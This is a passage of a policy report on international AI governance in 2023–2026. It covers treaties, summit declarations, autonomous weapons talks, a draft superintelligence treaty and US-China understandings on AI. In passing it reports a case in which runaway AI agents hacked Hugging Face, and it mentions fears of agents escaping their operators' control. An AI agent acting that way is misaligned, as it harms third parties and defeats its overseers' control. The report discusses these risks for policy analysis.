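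*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes the new body as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn, its aims under the agreement include ensuring that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Neither account mentions any duty on members to test models, report accidents or hold back a dangerous system. Although safety is a goal of the organisation, a member that did nothing about it would probably not be breaking the agreement.

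Agreements that found international organisations usually oblige members to pay contributions and take part in the governing bodies. There is good reason to make these agreements binding, because an organisation needs a budget, a legal identity and a headquarters that will outlast a change of government. Here the binding terms create an institution, but there is no sign yet that they restrain its members.

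The Shanghai organisation could still become important. The 1956 statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency did not make members accept inspections of all their nuclear material either. Most of those obligations came later, through the Non-Proliferation Treaty and separate agreements with each country. The Shanghai organisation could develop in the same way, but safety rules for the most advanced models would need the United States above all, because its companies build many of them. China gained a large membership quickly, but in doing so left the United States out.

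### Autonomous weapons

The United States, China and Russia take part in the talks on autonomous weapons, which are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its parties agreed in November 2013 to discuss weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a formal group of government experts started work in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which have no legal force. In 2023 they told the group to formulate elements of an instrument by 2026 but left open whether it would be binding.

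The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They have still adopted binding rules, including a 1995 protocol that banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before armies widely used such weapons. But consensus gives the most power to the governments that want the weakest rules, and on autonomous weapons those include some of the countries with the most advanced programmes.

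In September 2026 the expert group adopted its report by consensus. More than 70 states then declared that they were willing to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument at the Review Conference in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026). The institute campaigns for such a treaty, and its head of military AI governance argued that states already had an agreed draft text and needed only to open negotiations. This was optimistic, because governments had agreed on elements but left their legal status open. A government may accept a sentence as a description of good practice but refuse it as a legal duty.

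Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also wanted a binding agreement and had set 2026 as the deadline. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that both want more freedom to develop the weapons. China has supported a ban but defines the weapons so narrowly that the ban might cover very few of them.

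The week of talks ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. In diplomatic English, "elaborate" can mean either to draft a text or to develop an idea in more detail. Supporters of a treaty can therefore say that drafting has begun, but the decision does not commit Russia or the United States to a legally binding result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

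The Council of Europe's ministers also used the verb "elaborate" in their committee's mandate, but they specified a framework convention and said that it could include a binding legal instrument. Once the ministers had decided the legal form, the negotiators could argue about content. In the weapons talks, governments agree on some content but have not decided the form, and the consensus rule lets any government block that decision until 2028 or later.

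Supporters of a treaty could leave the forum. Governments frustrated with consensus did so over anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and both times they produced a strong ban that the United States, Russia and China did not join. A similar attempt on autonomous weapons would have plenty of support. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. A treaty among willing countries could perhaps stigmatise the weapons, but it would not bind the militaries most likely to field them. By staying in the forum, supporters kept every major military power in the talks but accepted at least two more years of delay. Activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts.

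### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Unlike the Council of Europe's convention, the draft regulates AI development itself and states most of its obligations precisely.

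Parties would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23. They would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, or about twenty times the limit for new runs. Existing models could stay in use.

Parties would also have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Someone with a hidden cluster below this limit could reach the monitored range of training but would need years to reach the banned range. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at best, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring starts, and about two years to reach 10^24, where the ban starts. Real training runs are less efficient and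 would take longer.

Fixed compute thresholds go out of date because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. The draft therefore restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence and lets an international technical body revise the thresholds. States would be delegating a lot of power to that body. By contrast, an amendment to the Council of Europe's convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it, which would be far too slow for revising a compute threshold.

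**Inspection.** The technical body would monitor declared chips and chip manufacturing, and could conduct challenge inspections where it suspected a secret site. Governments would share intelligence and protect whistleblowers. A ban on research is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people can work on an algorithm with ordinary computers.

**Withdrawal.** A party could leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, a formula familiar from nuclear treaties. During those months, it would have to help the technical body certify that it would be unable to build dangerous AI after leaving, including by giving up or disabling its chips. This condition is meant to prevent a government from using the treaty to catch up and then leaving, but it also severely limits the right to withdraw. A government that wanted to leave to resume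 training would have a strong incentive to ignore the condition, so the other parties would need a way to enforce it.

Enforcement under the draft would start with measures such as sanctions and appeals to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, parties could take "protective actions" to stop a dangerous project, including cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. They could take these actions even against countries that had not joined.

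This is the legally weakest part of the draft. A treaty cannot bind a country that has not consented to it, and the UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties, forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The coalition could argue that a strike would be self-defence because superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, but this would stretch the doctrine far beyond what most governments now accept. A treaty could still make such threats more predictable by setting out in advance what would provoke them. Their credibility against a nuclear-armed country would depend on factors no treaty can settle.

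Binding force would matter more for the draft treaty than for any AI treaty governments have signed. Governments would need domestic laws to restrict companies and researchers, an international body with authority over their chips, and obligations that lasted beyond one leader's term. The draft acknowledges that the political will for this does not exist. In the United States, the treaty would presumably also need the Senate's consent.

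### A treaty that depends on the risk

In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a milder design, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, after reviewing other proposals for international agreements. Developers could train models above a compute threshold, but only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developers' information security and internal governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

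Training above this proposal's threshold triggers scrutiny, whereas the superintelligence draft prohibits training above its threshold. A government that doubts the danger can expect its companies to pass the audits and continue, so the conditional treaty should be easier to sign. But it postpones the hardest disagreement from the negotiation until an audit goes badly. If the American and Chinese institutes examined an American model and disagreed about whether its risks were acceptable, either one side would have to accept a pause it thought unjustified or the other would have to let the training continue. The outcome would depend heavily on the voting rule, and a consensus rule would recreate the problem of the weapons talks.

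The institutes would also need new powers. The British and American ones have tested models mainly through voluntary arrangements with developers. To order a company to stop, the institutes would need legal authority, because a company facing a multibillion-dollar loss would challenge any order that had no basis in law.

### The Secretary-General's call

On 23 November 2026, two days after the weapons talks ended, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the call in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The word "framework" leaves the legal form open, since the Council of Europe used it for a treaty and governments often use it for non-binding texts.

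Such a framework could build on two existing UN bodies. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which presented a preliminary report at that meeting. They can discuss risks and assess evidence, but neither can inspect a data centre or demand information from a company. Strong oversight would therefore need new powers that only governments can grant.

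Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will be responsible for the deadline. It would leave very little time to conclude a treaty. The Council of Europe took about two years to get from a negotiating mandate to an adopted text, even though the governments involved broadly agreed on human rights and did not include China, India or Russia. More than two years after adoption, its convention was still not in force. A year is long enough for a political declaration, which would not need ratification and could include countries that would refuse a treaty. If governments meet the deadline at all, they will probably do so with a declaration.

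## Joint statements on AI

Since November 2023, governments have adopted five main joint statements on AI at summits and leaders' meetings, along with a separate declaration on its military uses. All six are political commitments. They take far less work than a treaty, so a government's signature on one is weak evidence that it plans to do anything differently.

### How officials write one

The host government usually drafts the statement and sends it to other governments, which ask for changes. There is no vote on the final text. A government that dislikes it can leave its name off, so the host has to decide which requested changes to accept.

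EU records show part of this process for the declaration India sought at its AI Impact Summit in February 2026. By 15 January the European Commission had told EU governments that it intended to discuss a text, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026). National officials received a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), on 10 February, with "A", "B" and "C" in place of the endorsing countries' names. The final version changed little except spelling and grammar. India had therefore settled the wording before the summit opened and had only to collect endorsements. It released the declaration a day late because it was "just trying to maximise the number" of signatories, as its IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said in The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*.

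No government had to ratify the text. On 13 February the Council of the EU informed national delegations that the Commission would endorse it for the whole Union, and the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) gave that task to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. The EU took about five weeks from first notice to endorsement, compared with twenty months from signing the Council of Europe's convention to ratifying it.

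Officials also choose verbs that avoid creating duties. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments "affirm" five times, "resolve" four times and "encourage" once. Affirming something states a belief, which nobody can breach. Governments used "encourage" for the conduct of others, mainly AI companies. "Resolve" comes close to a promise, but they resolved only to do things like "support" research and "sustain" a dialogue, without specifying amounts. They also kept discretion over what to do by writing "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. In New Delhi they used an even weaker verb, "take note", which acknowledges that something exists without supporting it.

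### The declaration on military AI

The United States revised its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in public, so the effect of softening a text is easier to see. It released the first version in February 2023. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that no other country publicly signed on. That version included norms on nuclear weapons, including one that humans should stay in control of decisions to use them. The United States removed these norms, and by 1 November 2023 the declaration had 32 endorsers. Removing them probably helped, but American diplomats had also had nearly nine months to ask for support.

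In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain some of the declaration's wording. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the declaration, but his co-author did not. Under the declaration, they write, militaries should "minimize" unintended bias, because nobody could eliminate it. The word "unintended" is there because a military may want some biases, for instance in software that favours air defence officers for promotion. Militaries should make their systems transparent and auditable, but only to their own defence personnel. Another government therefore cannot use the declaration to ask for evidence.

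The declaration's ten measures are worded as things states "should" do, but the endorsers also promised that they "will" implement them and release "appropriate information" about how. The United States could accept "will" because it had described the whole declaration as non-legally binding. It also had little to change, since CNAS judged that the first version mostly restated existing American policy, and the clause on bias comes from the Pentagon's own ethical principles. If the declaration changed any military's conduct, it was probably another country's, and each endorser decides how much to publish about any such change.

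In March 2024 the endorsers, by then 54 states, held their first plenary meeting and planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The declaration has no expiry date, so it formally still stands, but it is unclear whether the groups are active under the Trump administration. China and Russia were not among the first endorsers, according to DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*. They may have objected more to the declaration's American authorship than to its content.

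### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU adopted the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, and New Zealand joined almost a year later. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misused them or developers failed to control them. Their most specific promise was to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on the safety of these models. The only date in the text was 2024, when they planned to meet again.

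The governments met in Seoul that May and produced several texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration with an annex on AI safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They promised to agree on shared thresholds for severe risks, the points at which a model would be too dangerous without adequate safeguards. One example was a model that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. This was the summit's most ambitious promise on safety. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said the countries would develop proposals "over the coming months". China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the statement, according to MLex (2024).

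At the Paris summit in February 2025, 61 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. China and India were among them, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation (DW, 2025). A British spokesman said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with national security (City AM, *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*). Because these objections were nearly opposite, softening the text to satisfy one government could have made it useless to the other.

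In the text carried by the newswire CNW (2025), the Paris signatories merely "note" the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. Their clearest promise about risk is to "keep addressing" AI's effects on the integrity of information. Their follow-up is a list of events that other organisers were already planning, such as a summit in Kigali.

A year later in New Delhi, the United States signed the summit declaration. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, had told the summit the day before the declaration came out, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Signing was compatible with that position because the declaration placed no obligations on the United States. In the version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the word "voluntary" appears ten times and the word "safety"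 never appears. The closest thing to a safety promise is that governments "recognize the development of" a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. They set no deadline and said only that they looked forward to "continued cooperation".

Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations backed the text when India released it. The ministry's list now has 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Governments originally designed these summits to coordinate action on threats from advanced AI, according to TIME, but most of the fourth summit's text was about access, skills and economic growth.

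### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron took up the dangers of advanced models again at a meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) described the statement as still open to new endorsements. By the next day, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

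The published texts also differ slightly. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas needing urgent results. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". Canada may have posted an earlier draft. The difference has little practical effect because the word appears in a summary of the discussions and no commitment depends on it, but anyone who cites the Paris Call as support for verification will have to specify the version.

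The statement's most specific promise commits developers to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Although non-binding, the statement here covers a danger that the Council of Europe's binding convention mostly leaves out. Governments and companies also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

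Other parts are much weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that currently allows no outside testing could argue that this wording doesn't require it to change anything. On incident reporting, the signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. How much this requires depends on how demanding a country's standards are, and it requires nothing where there are none.

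The Paris Call has no deadlines and no shared limits on risk, and the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. About a week later, American officials signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine other countries, including Japan and the United Kingdom. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes it as an effort to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The Trump administration is therefore willing to sign joint statements on AI with a small group, at least when they protect American technology.

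### What changed afterwards

The AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, are the best-known result of the summits, but the Bletchley Declaration did not cause the creation of either the British or the American institute. The declaration does not mention institutes. Britain launched the first one in the weeks before the Bletchley summit, according to a minister's statement to the UK Parliament, and built it out of a taskforce it had set up earlier in 2023. The United States announced its own institute during the summit, two days after President Joe Biden issued a long-planned executive order on AI. The summit did give both governments a deadline for having something to announce.

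The case that the Seoul texts had an effect is stronger. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of coordinating their work. In the leaders' declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create AI safety institutes and promised to strive for cooperation by "nurturing networks between these organizations". Japan had already opened its institute that February. Six months after the summit, the institutes held the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco. The summit probably connected institutes that would have existed anyway.

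The network only partly fulfils the promise made at Bletchley. China signed up there to an "internationally inclusive" network but was not among the founding members. The Paris Call signatories refer to the network by its newer name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes also dropped "safety" from their names in 2025.

The International AI Safety Report depended more on the summits. At Bletchley, the British government announced a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full report before Paris and a second before New Delhi. Britain could hardly have assembled an advisory panel nominated by about thirty governments without first bringing them together, though it could have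 paid for a scientific review by itself. The Bletchley Declaration contains only a general aim of building "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding", so the meeting contributed more to the report than the declaration's text did. Governments do not have to act on the report's findings.

At Seoul, sixteen AI companies made a separate promise that, before the Paris summit, each would publish a framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would respond to them. Anyone could check whether a company had published its framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks, so the promise did not prompt theirs. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, around the time of the summit. They might have done so eventually anyway, but the timing suggests that the deadline had an effect.

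Governments have not published the shared risk thresholds they promised in Seoul, though officials may have worked on proposals in private. Neither the Paris statement nine months later nor the New Delhi declaration contained any thresholds, and in November 2026 the Paris Call signatories were still committing to establish a "common framework" for evaluating models and managing their risks. The governments had set no exact date for the thresholds and put nobody in charge, and several of them, including the United States and the United Kingdom, had changed leaders by the time of the Paris summit.

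Other promises are too vague to test. Nobody could show that a government had failed to "keep addressing" a risk or look forward to cooperation.

### Broad membership and weak content

The most common criticism is that hosts weaken the content of joint statements to win wide support. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the New Delhi declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" in Free Malaysia Today (2026). Kak argued that the wide support, especially from the United States, showed that the AI industry approved of the agenda.

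The record mostly supports this criticism. The New Delhi declaration has the most signatories but the least content on safety, and the military declaration attracted endorsers only after its nuclear norms were removed. The Paris Call is more specific and has about a tenth as many countries. But stronger language does not always mean fewer signatories. At Bletchley, the United States and China both accepted a warning about catastrophic harm, while the United States and Britain did not sign the 2025 Paris statement even though it was weak. Who governs a country and what its leaders think of regulation can matter more than a statement's wording.

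Defenders of joint statements reply that they lead to stronger arrangements. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the military declaration "incredibly significant" in CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* and thought it could offer a practical path to a binding agreement. Three years later, no binding agreement has followed. Kahn's argument is more persuasive when applied to institutions, since the network of institutes and Bengio's report both survived changes of government in London and Washington.

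Statements can also give governments a shared vocabulary, so that later negotiators do not have to start by arguing over what the problem is. Governments at Bletchley described the danger in a longer and more careful phrase than the Paris Call signatories, who three years later could use "model misalignment" and "loss of control" without explaining either. But that vocabulary is easy to lose. Of the 28 countries that warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi text, which contains no such warning.

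Britain now wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call, so Britain may have to decide how much of its wording to give up to get their signatures.

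## US-Chinese understandings on AI without a shared text

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, but they do not appear to have adopted a bilateral text on AI. Their presidents have reached some kind of understanding on AI at four meetings since November 2024. The public knows about these understandings from readouts, press briefings and television interviews.

### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

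The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the talks ended without a joint statement or any specific project. American officials complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their AI industry.

Six months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The White House announced that the two sides had affirmed the need to "maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China's foreign ministry included a closely matching sentence in its account. The Lima affirmation is the best documented of the four understandings because both governments officially recorded the same commitment. Geopolitechs calls it the first time the two countries' leaders formally confirmed that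 AI should not decide on nuclear strikes.

Neither government wrote down what human control means. On the weakest reading, a person only has to give the final order. AI could still interpret the satellite data that warns of an attack, estimate how many missiles are coming and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might accept the recommendation. On a stricter reading, people would have to check each of those steps. The two governments also did not say whether a leader could order an automatic retaliation in advance. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. If Sun is right, any limit has to allow some uses of AI in those systems and rule out others, and the Lima sentence does not specify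 which.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said in response to a reporter's question that the presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. He gave no agenda or date.

The White House had announced nothing formally by then, so the American version came from interviews. Bessent described a protocol on non-state actors, ranked the planned AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements, and said they could start within four to eight weeks. China did not confirm that timetable. When Fox News asked Trump whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he said "That could be", but added that it was "a little hard" to propose them while the countries were competing.

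The presidents had therefore agreed to talk but had not publicly settled on a subject. Bessent named one topic, and Guo named none. Neither government wrote down which officials would attend, or whether the talks would cover military uses or the danger that developers lose control of a system.

### The Washington summit, September 2026

The first session that China announced took place in September, about four months after the Beijing summit. China's Commerce Ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side. This time the chief trade negotiators, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, were in charge. That probably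 gave AI more political weight, but it also put AI safety in the same negotiations as tariffs, where either government could trade it for something else.

Bessent told CNBC that he had agreed with He on a formal dialogue and a hotline for AI safety incidents. Bessent wanted the two sides to reach a shared view of the main risks, including agents that escape their operators' control, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報. Bessent also blamed OpenAI's management for a recent case in which runaway AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools.

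Xi's state visit followed within days. According to the Chinese readout of the White House talks, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump"; 李 and 颜, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should play to their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and that humans must keep control of the technology.

The White House published its list of outcomes late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries would have a dialogue on "risks and benefits", meeting next by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese version, *Urgent* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, listed the same two outcomes and also placed the next round in November. The accounts match so closely that officials had probably agreed on the substance line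 by line. However, the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence", and the two governments may understand "super intelligence" differently.

Neither account defined an incident or listed what a government must disclose about one. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of event would justify using the channel. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, an American company's agents attacked another company, and the press covered it. Washington could decline to report such an event on the grounds that it was a domestic matter or that Beijing could learn about it from the press. A warning would be most useful after a near miss inside a laboratory, which no newspaper would report, but a government could also most easily keep quiet about that kind of event.

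At the same summit, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They announced no shared document for AI incidents, possibly because military officers have decades of practice in deciding what belongs in a crisis memorandum, while nobody has much experience with warnings about AI.

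### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said it would advance the new dialogue, in which he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. That day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

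The claim that the presidents reached an understanding on military AI rests on an interview Bessent gave to CNBC the next day. Reuters quoted him describing its scope more narrowly each time, first as "any military decisions", then as "major military actions", and finally as only the launch of a major operation. The table applies each version to three cases.

| Bessent's wording | A ship's defences shoot down a missile with no human decision | A drone picks its own targets in an operation that a general ordered | Software starts a large attack by itself |
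|---|---|---|---|
| Humans "always" involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Probably allowed | Depends on whether the strike is "major" | Forbidden |
| No "major military operation" launched "without a human being involved" | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

The first version would outlaw defensive systems that navies have used for decades, so neither president probably meant it literally. The last would permit most of the autonomous weapons that diplomats have spent thirteen years discussing. All three versions also require only that a human be "involved", which arguably includes an officer who watches a screen while the software acts. This is weaker than the "control" that the two countries affirmed in Lima.

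Bessent's remarks were unscripted, and a treasury secretary does not normally speak for the armed forces. The narrowing may therefore reflect imprecise wording more than any limit the presidents discussed. If they had adopted a shared text, anyone could look up which version they had accepted.

China does not appear to have confirmed the understanding. In its official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not report that Trump agreed to this, and it does not mention military use. A fuller Chinese version, 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump", 2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", but it does not mention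 military AI either. The White House does not appear to have published a text on the subject. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

China's silence has at least two possible explanations. Beijing may have agreed but prefer not to discuss limits on its armed forces in public. Or Xi may have repeated his general line about human control, Trump may have nodded, and Bessent may have described the exchange as an agreement. The Chinese readout is compatible with both. Until Beijing says more, the Shenzhen understanding is one government's description of a conversation, which is considerably weaker evidence of a commitment than the matching sentences from Lima.

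It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* still described the talks as due. Neither government appears to have announced a session since, and no results are public. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and the hotline, so Bessent and He may have discussed them alongside the summit without calling it a formal round. Xinhua reported that the presidents did agree to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The plan might eventually cover AI, although the two governments may understand that phrase differently.

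### How an understanding can hold without a text

Governments sometimes keep to limits that they never wrote down. The American economist Thomas Schelling explained how in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In what he called tacit bargaining, each side watches what the other does and draws conclusions from it, knowing that the other is doing the same. Each has to guess where the other expects the limit to be, but neither has to make an offer.

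Schelling tested this kind of guessing by asking people where in New York they would go to meet someone if the two had not arranged a place and could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When he asked for a time, almost everyone chose noon. Noon is better than 12:20 only because each person expects the other to think of it. Such an obvious solution is now called a focal point.

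Schelling applied the same idea to limited war. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, although Japan used it against Chinese troops. Schelling argued that "no gas" worked as a limit because it was simple. A rule allowing some gas would have had to specify how much, where and against whom, and enemies could hardly have settled those questions by watching each other fight.

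By this test, the Lima affirmation fares better than the Shenzhen understanding. "No machine decides to use nuclear weapons" is close to an all-or-nothing rule, though its edges are unclear. "No major operation without a human" is like a rule allowing some gas, because each government has to guess which operations the other considers major. Bessent's first version, covering any military decision, would be a much clearer focal point, but both militaries would probably break it at once.

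Violations are also easier to detect in Schelling's examples than in AI. Soldiers notice a gas attack, but they can't tell by looking at an enemy missile whether a person or a program chose its target.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has applied the idea of parallel restraint to AI. Washington and Beijing would each restrain their own developers, without a formal bargain, because each fears what uncontrolled AI could do to its own country. Neither government would have to trust the other to keep an agreement, and Washington would not need a Senate vote.

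Understandings without a shared text work best for dangers that a country faces from its own systems. If a Chinese model could help terrorists build a weapon, Beijing has reason to secure that model whatever Washington does. Such understandings work less well when restraint would weaken a country's competitive position. Trump said in May that guardrails were hard to combine with competition. In the CNBC interview after Shenzhen, Bessent claimed that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The understandings reached so far fit this pattern, as none calls for either country to train a smaller model or delay a release.

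Parallel restraint also requires that each side can see the other's. Bessent said in May that American companies' cooperation with their government on safety had all been voluntary. Chinese officials who wanted to match American restraint would have to work out what private companies were doing and whether they would continue.

### A repeated game

A simple model shows when fear of losing the other side's cooperation is enough to make each side keep its word. Suppose two governments have promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents. In every round, each either complies or cheats by hiding an incident. Each scores 3 if both comply and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it scores 5 and the other scores 0.

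In a single round this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both cheat.

Now suppose the rounds continue indefinitely and each government complies until the other cheats, then cheats in every round after that. Let *d* be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one. If *d* is one half, a point in the next round is worth half a point now, and a point in the round after that is worth a quarter. Leaders have a low *d* if they are impatient or think the relationship may soon collapse.

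Complying for ever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in each later round, which adds up to 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Complying is at least as good when

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least one half. Cheating gains 2 points once but loses 2 points in every later round, and those losses outweigh the gain only if future rounds count for enough.

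| Weight on the next round | Value of complying | Value of cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | Cheating pays |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Exactly balanced |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | Complying pays |

This calculation involves no treaty or court. But it depends on several assumptions, most importantly that each side sees any cheating by the other before the next round begins.

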